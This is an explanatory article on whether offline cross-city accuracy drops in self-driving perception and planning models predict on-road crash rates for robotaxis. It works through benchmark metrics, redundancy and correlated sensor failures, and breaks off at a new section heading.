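# Whether offline accuracy drops between cities predict on-road safety in a new city

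## What is measured offline, and what counts as safety in a new city

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with no human driver on board. Companies launch robotaxi service city by city. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's public crash record, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

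Much of the software in a self-driving car learns from recordings of driving. Models that detect road users and forecast their motion usually score worse on recordings from a city that was absent from their training data. This loss of score is called the cross-city drop. Researchers measure it offline, by scoring a model on recorded data without letting it drive a vehicle. Safety concerns crashes on real streets, which depend on the whole driving stack: sensors, maps, perception, prediction, planning, control and the fallbacks that take over when a part fails. The crash rate describes this whole stack rather than a single model, and it has different units from the drop, so it is not obvious how to infer one from the other.

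### Perception, prediction and planning

Perception turns sensor data, usually from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), into a list of the things around the car. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes a list in which each object has a position, size, orientation and velocity, and points out that the car will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

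Prediction uses that list to forecast where each road user will be over the next few seconds. A cyclist near a junction might turn or carry straight on, so prediction models commonly output several candidate paths per road user.

Planning sets the car's own path. In older designs, separate modules do the three jobs. In newer "end-to-end" designs, engineers train the whole chain together, from sensor data to planned path.

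### How researchers score them

The standard score for detection is average precision, and the version that matters most here comes from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and three districts of Singapore. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance, on the ground, of the centre of a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model found. A model that reports more of its doubtful detections gains recall and usually loses precision. Average precision is the normalised area under the curve of precision against recall, leaving out the noisy parts where either falls below 10%. Caesar and colleagues average this score over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over ten classes of object.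 A pedestrian placed 1.5 metres from the true spot therefore counts as found at 2 and 4 metres but missed at 0.5 and 1. A perfect detector would score 1, and a conventional lidar detector that Deniz and Koçyiğit used for comparison scores 0.596.

For prediction the usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between a predicted path and the recorded one. Averaged over T points in time, it is

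ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖predicted position at t − recorded position at t‖

and the final displacement error is the same distance at the last point only. Where a model offers several candidate paths, *HiMAP* (2026) follows the common practice of scoring only the closest one, and counts a miss when the final error exceeds 2 metres.

Researchers apply the same measure to planning, with a human driver's recorded path as the reference. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reports the average error of four-second plans for each of 17 cities. A safe plan can still have a large error, for example when the human passed a parked van and the model plans to wait behind it. Many papers therefore also report a planned-collision rate. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which places a box the size of the car at each point of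 the planned path and checks whether it overlaps the box of any recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

Error figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes two conventions: taking the error at exactly three seconds, or averaging every error up to three seconds. *SparseDrive* (2024) reports an error of 0.61 metres for the smaller version of its model, using running averages. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.13 metres for SparseDrive on clean nuScenes data, scoring endpoints and keeping only frames with a full three seconds of future. That gap is about as large as the one produced by a move to another continent in the example below.

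A more recent planning score tries to measure whether a plan is any good, whatever the human did. In the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, a controller steers a simulated car along the plan for four seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded motion. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model. On a scale of 0 to 100 it is

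PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

where every term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance the car covers along its route as a share of an estimated safe maximum. ("Ego" is the field's word for the car under test.)
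- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the car, holding its speed and heading, would hit another vehicle within a set time.
- C, comfort, depends on limits to acceleration and jerk.

A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 92. If the car clips a traffic cone, the score falls to 46, and if it hits a cyclist, to 0. The formula applies to one scene at a time. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that putting a dataset's average NC, DAC and other subscores into it does not give the dataset's average score.

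This score also depends on which scenes are included. On unfiltered recordings, a policy that holds the car's speed and heading constant scores 79, while human drivers score 91. *NAVSIM* removes the easy scenes and those where the human path scored badly. On the remaining scenes, the same policy scores 22 and the humans score 95.

### Open loop, closed loop and zero-shot

All of the tests above are open-loop, meaning that the model's output does not affect its next input. This includes NAVSIM, which moves a simulated car, because the planner produces one plan at the start of the scene and receives no further input. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the situation it must handle next. For example, if the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next camera image is taken from that new position.

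*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a snowball effect in closed-loop driving, in which small deviations compound until the car is in a situation it cannot handle. But a closed loop also gives the planner a chance to correct a bad plan before the car has driven it. Public roads are closed loops too, and there other drivers also react to the car.

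Zero-shot transfer means using a model in a new city without training it on data from that city. Ordinary benchmark scores do not measure this. The standard nuScenes split, for example, includes scenes from Boston and Singapore in both the training and the test data, so *CityGen* (2026) built a separate test in which models train only on Singapore and are scored on Boston. Zero-shot results are often the baseline for a new method, as in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). This baseline is harsher than the situation a robotaxi company faces, because the company will normally have mapped the new city and driven there for some time before it removes the human driver.

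### Safety as a crash rate

On-road safety is usually measured in crashes per million miles, split by severity. Waymo publishes separate rates for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a serious injury or death. It counts only rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the vehicle. Severity matters because the mildest contacts are the most common and are a poor measure of harm. In 41% of Waymo's reported single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

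A crash rate means little unless it is compared with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its fleet uses, raises the injury figure to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Each adjustment is open to argument, though the company releases the underlying data. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77.

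"Safe in a new city" can mean that a fleet crashes less than local human drivers do, or that it crashes no more than it did in its old city. Human benchmarks vary so much between cities that a fleet can meet one standard and fail the other. For injury crashes, the benchmark is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet's own injury-crash rate doubled when it moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, its advantage over local drivers would still grow. If a fleet moved from San Francisco to Phoenix and its rate stayed the same, it would look worse against local drivers.

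The cross-city drop compares the same model's accuracy in two cities, so it bears most directly on whether the fleet is as safe in the new city as it was in the old one. A city council deciding whether to welcome the fleet may care more about how it compares with local drivers. Neither comparison settles whether a system is safe enough to launch. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide that, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

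### From Boston to Singapore

Fang and colleagues provide a clear example of a drop. They trained SparseDrive on only the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore, with no added noise or bad weather. The last column below, which is not theirs, converts the planned-collision rate into collisions per mile.

| Test location | Displacement error | Planned-collision rate | Naive collisions per mile |
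|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.05 |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.24 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.27 |

The drop is real, and missing training data probably explains most of it. When trained on both cities, *SparseDrive* had an average error of 0.61 metres across them, which would be odd if Singapore were simply a much harder place to drive. In *RoCA* (2025), fine-tuning a Boston-trained SparseDrive on Singapore recordings cut its error on scenes with turns from 1.06 to 0.79 metres. The move from Boston to Singapore is severe, though, because traffic switches from the right side of the road to the left. A fleet going from Phoenix to Atlanta faces no comparable change.

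How much performance drops between cities depends on the measure. Displacement error roughly doubles, while the planned-collision rate rises between 10 and 51 times. The two measures also don't track each other within Singapore, where Queenstown and One-North have almost the same displacement error but collision rates that differ by a factor of four and a half. In a small set of Singapore scenes with strong interaction between road users, Fang and colleagues found a lower displacement error than in any of the three districts as a whole (0.84 metres), but a higher planned-collision rate (1.15%).

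The collision column does not measure on-road safety, because the crash rate it implies is implausibly high. A three-second plan at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres, so about 54 plans laid end to end make a mile. If 0.51% of them ended in a collision, the car would have 54 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.27 collisions a mile, or about one every four miles. That is some 400,000 times Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The nuScenes cars averaged 16 km/h, less than half the speed assumed here, and at that speed the same percentage gives about 0.6 collisions a mile.

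The offline number is not a crash rate in either city. If it were, SparseDrive would hit something about every 190 miles even in Boston, where it was trained, which is about 8,000 times Waymo's injury-crash rate. Some gap is expected because SparseDrive is a research model that Waymo's fleet does not run on, but this one is implausibly large.

Several things inflate the offline collision rate. The recorded car never follows the plan, so the planner has no chance to correct it. *SparseDrive* gives collision rates of 0.01% at one second, 0.05% at two and 0.18% at three after training on both cities. Most of these collisions therefore come late, and a real car would have replanned many times before the third second. Other road users cannot react either, so if the plan slows down earlier than the human did, a recorded car may drive through the back of the test vehicle. The usual half-metre grid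 can also produce false collisions. When Zhai and colleagues used it to check the recorded human paths, about 2% of them "collided" with something, although the drivers had hit nothing. SparseDrive's own check avoids that error by comparing the vehicles' outlines directly, so the grid cannot explain the figures in the table. Finally, the rate ignores severity, so a brushed mirror counts as much as a struck pedestrian.

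At most, then, the ratio between cities could carry information. One way to put it is to write the crash rate as R = k × C, where C is the rate of planned collisions per mile and k is the share of them that survive replanning, other people's reactions and the rest of the driving stack to become real crashes. Then

R(new) / R(old) = [k(new) / k(old)] × [C(new) / C(old)]

Offline tests measure only the last factor. If k were the same in both cities, which the offline data do not establish, the crash rate in Holland Village would be 51 times the rate in Boston.

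Even the last factor is uncertain. The whole nuScenes validation set is 150 scenes, or 50 minutes of driving, which is about eight miles at the dataset's average speed. Zhai and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.05 percentage points on this set amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. Boston's 0.01% would be half a sample, which is possible only because the rate is averaged over three time horizons, so a plan that collides at just one of them counts as a third of a collision. The figure could therefore come from one or two plans, and another one or two would have cut the factor from 51 to about 25. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

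People who disagree about what cross-city drops mean mostly disagree about k. Some think the drops overstate the danger, because maps, redundant sensors, cautious planning and local testing catch most of the extra errors before they cause a crash. Others think the drops understate it, because a single unfamiliar condition can make several supposedly independent safeguards fail together (a common-cause failure), so k rises in the same places as C. A third view is that the errors the benchmarks count are not the ones that lead to crashes, so no stable k connects those errors to crashes.

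## The case that accuracy drops overstate the danger

Engineers who build whole driving systems tend to believe that k is very small, and that a company can keep it small in a new city. Weast (2020) wrote in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that research leaderboards for object detection have "very little correlation to an AV in the real world", because no self-driving car relies on a single sensor or algorithm. He worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

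Weast also proposed counting a sensing mistake as a failure only if it could lead to a crash. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road would not count, because detecting it would not have changed what the car did. Losing sight of a car in one frame out of 60 probably would not count either, though average precision penalises both mistakes.

A cross-city accuracy drop might therefore overstate the danger. The model that researchers test may be less prepared for the new city than the one that will drive there, and most of the tested model's errors might not cause a crash.

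### What operators do before they launch

Zero-shot tests score a model without adapting it to the new city, but robotaxi companies do a good deal of local work before they launch. Waymo (2023) described taking a small fleet, closed to the public, to a new city. Human specialists first drive the cars manually. The cars then drive themselves while specialists report anything unusual, and engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the city to measure how well it generalises. Waymo (2026) also announced manual driving as the first step in Sacramento. *Zoox takes robotaxi services to more US cities* (Leggett, 2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is beginning with manual mapping in Houston and San Diego.

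Waymo also says this work is becoming less necessary. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, calls the company's software a "generalizable Driver". In each city, Waymo compares the software's driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. It says these peculiarities "are becoming fewer with every city". By July 2026, Waymo described its sixth-generation system as "confidently navigating new cities". It had opened its service to the public in more than ten cities and was about to begin driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

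If that is right, a benchmark that trains on Boston alone exaggerates the problem, because a model trained on a dozen cities will encounter less that is new to it. But Waymo gives no count of the peculiarities and no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the drop is shrinking. The claim also implies that there is a drop, since otherwise there would be nothing to refine. The cities named so far are all American. Waymo has announced plans for London and Singapore, which will be a harder test because traffic there keeps left.

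The argument from preparation is weaker for companies that plan to do less local work, because their situation is closer to the one zero-shot benchmarks measure. Wayve, a British company, develops driving software for other firms' vehicles. Sacra's business analysis, *Generalizable Driving Models Enable Expansion*, describes such software as a "reusable driving brain" that a company can sell without operating every city itself. Wayve and Uber launched autonomous rides in London in September 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International (2026), but London is Wayve's home city, so the launch provides little evidence about transfer to new cities.

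### From an error to a crash

The other half of the argument is about what happens after a model makes a mistake. It is easiest to see as a product:

crashes per mile = n × e × s × a × h

- n is the number of encounters per mile, meaning moments when the car has to notice another road user and respond.
- e is the chance that the main perception channel makes an error in an encounter.
- s is the chance that no other channel catches the error.
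- a is the chance that the planner does not absorb it, for example by driving slowly enough to stop once the error clears.
- h is the chance that the other road user does not avoid the car.

In the earlier formula R = k × C, C corresponds to n × e, and k corresponds to s × a × h. Each factor is a probability given that everything before it has already gone wrong, so the multiplication is exact even if the safeguards aren't independent. But people usually estimate each factor separately and then multiply, which does assume independence.

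The numbers in the next table are illustrative and come from no real fleet.

| | Old city | New city, frozen model | New city, after preparation | New city, weaker back-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n, encounters per mile | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| e, error | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| s, no other channel catches it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| a, planner does not absorb it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
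| h, other party does not avoid it | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

In the old city, the main channel makes 2,000 errors per million miles, and one in 4,000 of them leads to a crash. Offline errors clearly overstate the danger in the sense that very few of them cause crashes.

A safeguard that works equally well in both cities lowers both crash rates by the same proportion. If the frozen model's error rate triples, the crash rate triples too, however good the safeguard is, so such safeguards do not make the accuracy drop overstate the change in danger. The crash rate could grow by less than the error rate if preparation brings e back down or improves the later factors, as in the third column, or if most of the extra errors are harmless. For example, if the extra cars a detector misses in a new city are mostly distant and parked,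 its average precision falls but e hardly changes, because e counts only errors in encounters that matter. Weast's narrow definition of failure makes this plausible, though we cannot tell from average precision whether it is true.

The view is strongest as a claim about absolute risk. If the figures in the table were injury crashes, the frozen model's 1.5 per million miles would still be less than half of Waymo's average human benchmark of 3.77. However, in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), who lead Mobileye, argue that a driving system should both match human crash statistics and eliminate unreasonable risk. By that standard, a fleet with a low average crash rate could still fail if, for example, it had a known weakness with one city's cyclists.

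Zoox does a similar general kind of calculation for its whole operation. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the company combines simulation, closed-course tests and road data, and adds up the risks from hardware, software and operations. It relies on analysis more than Waymo did because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over. Qi Hommes, a vice president at Zoox, said that after 3 million miles the company has "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction".

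Three million miles is enough to check predictions about common crashes, but not about the most severe ones. In the cities where Waymo operates, the human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, or about 0.6 in 3 million miles. A robotaxi only as safe as a human driver would therefore have a slightly better than even chance of having no such crash over that distance. Axios also points out that the framework reflects Zoox's own method and assumptions, and that no independent body has certified it.

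### Prior maps

A prior map is a detailed survey of the streets, stored in the car. It typically records the position and direction of lanes, along with stop lines, traffic lights and speed limits. The car locates itself on the map, so it doesn't have to infer the road layout from its sensors alone.

A stored map removes a whole class of errors, because the car already has the direction of every lane. SparseDrive had to infer Singapore's lanes from camera images. Road layout probably accounts for some of the doubling in its displacement error, and a map might remove that part. Mobileye lists maps as one of four ways to lengthen the average time between failures, along with offline validation, redundant perception and formal rules for keeping a safe distance.

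The main objection to relying on maps is that roads change. Fortune (2024) reported that Aicha Evans, Zoox's chief executive, told a conference that the company's technology depends on mapping, and that falling or ploughed snow may make the roads differ from the maps. Roadworks have the same effect in any weather. An outdated map can be worse than none if the planner relies on it, and every channel that uses the map will have the same error at the same time. Mobileye builds its maps from data gathered by large numbers of ordinary cars, which should make them easier to keep current. The timing of a launch also helps, because a company that has just surveyed a city has its most current map when its models have had the least exposure to that city.

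Maps also don't contain pedestrians or cyclists, and this limit matters more for cross-city drops. A map can show the car where a crossing is, so that it slows down in advance, but the car still has to detect the people on it. Any loss in detecting moving road users therefore stays in e.

### Cautious planning

A planner can allow for perception being late or slightly wrong. Weast describes Mobileye's version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns cautious driving into formulas. The car keeps enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes hard. It allows for a pedestrian who might step out from behind a truck, and it gives way to a driver running a red light even when its own light is green. It can also keep larger gaps to account for known sensor errors.

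Slowing from 30 to 20 mph can more than double the time a car has to detect a pedestrian it initially missed. Suppose the pedestrian is standing in the lane 40 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, so it can travel 18 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before it has to detect the pedestrian. At 20 mph, it needs 11 metres to stop, which leaves 29 metres, or 3.2 seconds.

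During that time the car keeps looking. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) connects the errors of a perception system to the safety of the vehicle by counting how often the system updates its distance estimate inside a braking window:

number of looks = f × r / v

where f is the number of updates per second, r the length of the window and v the speed. At ten updates a second, the car in the example gets about 14 looks at 30 mph and 32 at 20 mph. If each look missed the pedestrian one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance of missing 14 times in a row would be one in 100 trillion.

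That number is not believable, because errors in successive frames are not independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, and a pedestrian behind a van is hidden in both. Independent errors are the most optimistic case even in the analysis itself. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…?*, suggest as a rough assumption that little correlation is left once the car has moved 10 metres. On that assumption, the car gets about two independent looks at 30 mph and three at 20 mph, so the chance of missing every time is one in 100 at 30 mph and one in 1,000 at 20 mph. Driving cautiously still helps a lot, but far less than it would if every frame were an independent look.

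However, a planner can leave extra room only for road users the car has detected. Weast acknowledges that the safety formulas require accurate positions and speeds for other road users. Wide gaps can give the car time to react to a cyclist it detects late, but if it never detects the cyclist, only its generally low speed helps.

Mobileye points out that the safest possible car would crawl down a residential street with parked cars on both sides, in case a child on an electric bike shot out, and would block the traffic behind it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and the answer depends on the place. Weast notes that a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy. His formulas contain adjustable assumptions about how hard other drivers brake and how abruptly they change lanes, so a company has to set this safeguard for local habits as well. If it keeps the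 old city's settings, a may rise along with e.

An overly cautious car also creates some danger, because it brakes for things that aren't there. Weast treats these false alarms as merely uncomfortable if the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but he observes in the same paper that people often follow too closely. In Waymo's record, front-to-rear collisions show the smallest improvement over human drivers of any type of injury crash, at 48%. That figure does not separate crashes where the Waymo car braked sharply from those where it was waiting at a light.

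### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies also keep people on call. Electrek reports that staff at Zoox's Fusion Centers provide "teleguidance" to help its vehicles through complex situations. If a car meets a closed lane that it cannot interpret, it can stop and request help, and a person can suggest a way round. The main safety benefit is probably indirect, in that remote help makes stopping an acceptable option. Without it, the car would have to continue without knowing the right route or block the road indefinitely.

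Remote assistance depends on the car detecting that it is in difficulty. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, the car will not call for help, and no operator could respond within the 1.4 seconds of the example above. Remote assistance therefore lowers a only for errors that the system detects. A new city will probably produce more errors of both kinds, detected and undetected. Unfamiliar road markings might make the system hesitate, while an unfamiliar type of vehicle might go undetected. Offline scores do not separate the two kinds, although the difference matters to a company with remote operators.

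### Overlapping cameras, lidar and radar

The argument depends mostly on s, the chance that no other sensor catches an error. Sensors fail for different physical reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera blinded by direct sunlight while the radar keeps measuring distances. Waymo says in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) that the radar on its newest system tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in all lighting and weather.

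Most companies use sensor fusion, which merges their sensors' data into a single picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that fused sensors complement one another but are not real back-ups. Mobileye instead has one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, and each builds its own picture of the world. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two test cars that the company built to make sure either channel can manage alone, one that drives only on cameras and one that drives without them. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

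If two independent channels each miss 1 in 10,000 encounters, both will miss the same encounter only once in 100 million. Weast starts from a human injury-crash rate of about 2 per 100,000 hours of driving. Two independent channels that each failed at that rate would fail together 4 times in 10 billion hours, or 50,000 times less often.

The same approach works for decisions that are not a simple yes or no. A majority vote makes little sense when three systems each draw the lane in a slightly different place, so Mobileye has a primary system propose an answer and a "guardian" check it. If the guardian rejects the answer, a fallback system takes over. The final answer is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong answer is at most about 3ε².

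All of this depends on independence. Suppose that 5% of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats both channels, such as a pedestrian standing behind a van. Writing p for the miss rate of one channel and β for the shared fraction, the joint miss rate is roughly

joint miss rate ≈ β × p + p²

With p at 1 in 10,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is 1 in 100 million, so shared causes account for nearly all joint failures. The pair still fails 20 times less often than one channel, but 500 times more often than it would if the channels were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same formula with the correlation between the two channels' errors in place of β.

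If a new city triples each channel's misses, the effect on the joint rate depends on β, and especially on whether the channels share the *extra* misses.

| Assumption | Joint misses per million encounters, old city | New city | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels independent | 0.01 | 0.09 | ×9 |
| 5% of misses shared in both cities | 5 | 15 | ×3 |
| Shared fraction rises from 5% to 15% | 5 | 45 | ×9 |
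| None of the extra misses shared | 5 | 5.1 | about the same |

The first two rows show that redundancy lowers risk but doesn't protect against relative increases. Independent channels are the safest by far, but their joint rate rises the most in proportion because both factors in the product triple. When shared causes dominate, the joint rate follows the single-channel rate. Redundancy would cancel out the cross-city drop only in the last row's case, which requires each channel's new mistakes to be ones the other doesn't make.

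Some evidence suggests that real detectors don't miss objects independently. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes validation data and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same object 2.9% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, about 1.8 times as often, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.16.

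The second sensor still caught 72% of the nearby objects that the camera detector had missed, which makes s about 0.28. That share fell with distance, to 24% beyond 50 metres. These are research detectors, and many of the objects they missed were probably small or partly hidden, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a production car overlooks something it needs to brake for. The correlation between the two sensors' misses is more informative than the miss rates, because objects that are difficult for one sensor tend to be difficult for the other, and a production car meets difficult objects too. It is unknown whether the correlation stays near 0.16 when misses are a thousand times rarer.

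Fusing lidar and camera data can make a system more vulnerable to sensor faults. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that the fusion detectors of the time detected nothing when all the lidar points disappeared, even though their camera images were intact. Newer designs try to correct this, but fusion systems still rely on the two sensors unequally. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a shifted or rotated camera rarely led to safety violations, because the lidar compensated, whereas the same fault in the lidar was among the most dangerous. Strong light that disturbed both sensors at once also made violations much more frequent.

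Radar, the third sensor, also overlaps unevenly with the others. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radars on the nuScenes vehicles missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, though those radars were mounted low and had poor resolution. Waymo's newer imaging radar is presumably much better, but the evidence for that is a description of what it can track, without a measured miss rate.

### Does a new city make the channels fail together?

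There seems to be no published measurement of whether the shared fraction rises in an unfamiliar city, and the indirect evidence points both ways.

The best reason to expect the two channels' errors to become more correlated in a new city is that both channels usually learn from the same places. A camera network and a lidar network trained in Phoenix have both learned from Phoenix's vehicles, street furniture and pedestrians, and neither has been trained on anything Phoenix lacks. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that sharing training data makes errors more alike. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the more two models' training differed, the less similar their errors were, with models trained on different datasets having the least similar errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured an error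 correlation of 0.71. Giving the two networks different architectures left the correlation unchanged, but training them on separate data reduced it to 0.58. At a correlation near 0.6, a second channel catches only about 40% of the first one's misses.

Those networks were all given the same kind of image, so the figure may not apply to cameras and lidar. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving the networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, the correlation fell further, though not far enough to give the benefit that independence would. The correlation of 0.16 from real camera and lidar detectors is more relevant and considerably more encouraging.

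Local conditions might also raise the shared fraction. Parked vans on narrow streets hide people from every sensor on the car. Possenti and colleagues describe faults that combine an external disturbance with a worn or misaligned sensor, such as fog with a lidar that has drifted out of position. A move from Phoenix to a foggier city would presumably bring more of these faults.

Some causes that make sensors miss objects together, however, are in the car itself. Possenti and colleagues also point to software faults, which corrupt or delay data before fusion, and to calibration faults, which displace one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Many of these faults would occur about as often in Atlanta as in Phoenix. They would add about the same number of joint misses in both cities, so they would make up a smaller share of the total when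 a new city adds other errors.

Many of the differences between cities, such as the colour of taxis or the design of signs, also show up only in camera images. And not every detection method needs training on similar objects. Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras, and triangulation should still work on a delivery tricycle that was absent from the training data.

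Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images by how uncertain the networks were. On the images where the networks were most confident, their errors were almost perfectly correlated, possibly because some of those images were mislabeled. The correlation fell to about 0.25 on the images where the networks were least certain. If that pattern holds for driving, the danger in a new city depends heavily on whether unfamiliar streets make perception uncertain or confidently wrong.

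Companies could find out, but the work required depends on what they want to show. Redundancy appeals to engineers partly because it seems to shorten testing. Mobileye describes validating each channel on tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Gottschalk and colleagues object that this saving assumes the channels fail independently, and that proving independence takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. If each channel misses 1 in 10,000 encounters, showing that the correlation between their misses is low enough to ignore would take about 270 million encounters. They also doubt that the result would hold in another place or at another time.

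Telling a shared fraction of 5% from one of 15% is far easier. In 500,000 encounters at the tripled miss rate, one would expect about 8 joint misses if the fraction is 5% and 23 if it is 15%. Joint misses are hard to notice in practice, because when both channels miss a cyclist, the car's own log shows an empty road. Someone has to go through the recordings and label the people the car never detected.

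## The case that accuracy drops understate the danger

Some safety engineers think the people a car never detects matter far more than its average accuracy. One of them is Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years. He argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that safety is "won or lost on the so-called edge cases".

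Koopman uses "edge case" to mean anything under-represented in a car's training data, even if it is common in the world. By that definition, a fleet can face many new edge cases just by moving to another city. A winter parka, which is common in Denver, is an edge case for a model trained only in Phoenix.

The crash rate equals the error rate times the share of errors that become crashes. On this view, that share rises along with the error rate, so the crash rate grows by more than the accuracy drop suggests.

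### Averages hide rare failures

Suppose a detector fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters in the old city and 2 of every 1,000 in the new one. Its accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, which most benchmarks are too small to measure. The effect on the crash rate depends on which encounters the extra failures occur in.

If the extra failures are brief and scattered, the planner absorbs most of them, as it did before. With the illustrative figures used earlier for the old city, the crash rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 per million miles. But if all the extra failures involve people in one kind of clothing whom the detector never finds, driving slowly enough to stop once the error clears doesn't help, because the error doesn't clear. The chance, a, that the planner fails to absorb the error rises from 1 in 10 to 1 for those encounters. The crash rate then reaches 5.5 per million miles, 11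 times the old one, for the same drop in accuracy.

Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Few people wear bright yellow on a dry day, so this fault would barely change average accuracy, but at roadworks it could cause the system to miss most of the people present.

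Koopman compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets. The odds of a jackpot are 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly not include one, and a model trained on it would not learn to predict one. Severe crashes are about as hard to sample. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that causes serious injury or death roughly once every 5 million miles, and the nuScenes validation set covers about eight miles.

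He also argues that rare events have a "heavy tail", meaning that each kind carries negligible risk but there are so many kinds that their total risk is large. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would meet about 200 odd situations a week, but any particular kind only about once a year. Even if each kind were fixed when it first came up, the fleet would still not have met about a third of them after a year. More cars would find them sooner, but would also meet the remaining unfixed kinds more often. Koopman's rule of thumb, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, is that every tenfold growth in a fleet turns a new set of quirks into problems.

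The best reply is Waymo's driving record. Its 271 million driverless miles include rare events in proportion to how often its cars meet them, and its injury-crash rate is still less than a fifth of the human benchmark. Rare events have not yet caused enough injuries to cancel that advantage. When the total was a little over 100 million miles, Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of them came from older versions of the software. The record is also least informative about a city the fleet has just entered, because almost none of the miles were driven there.

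### Small errors can compound

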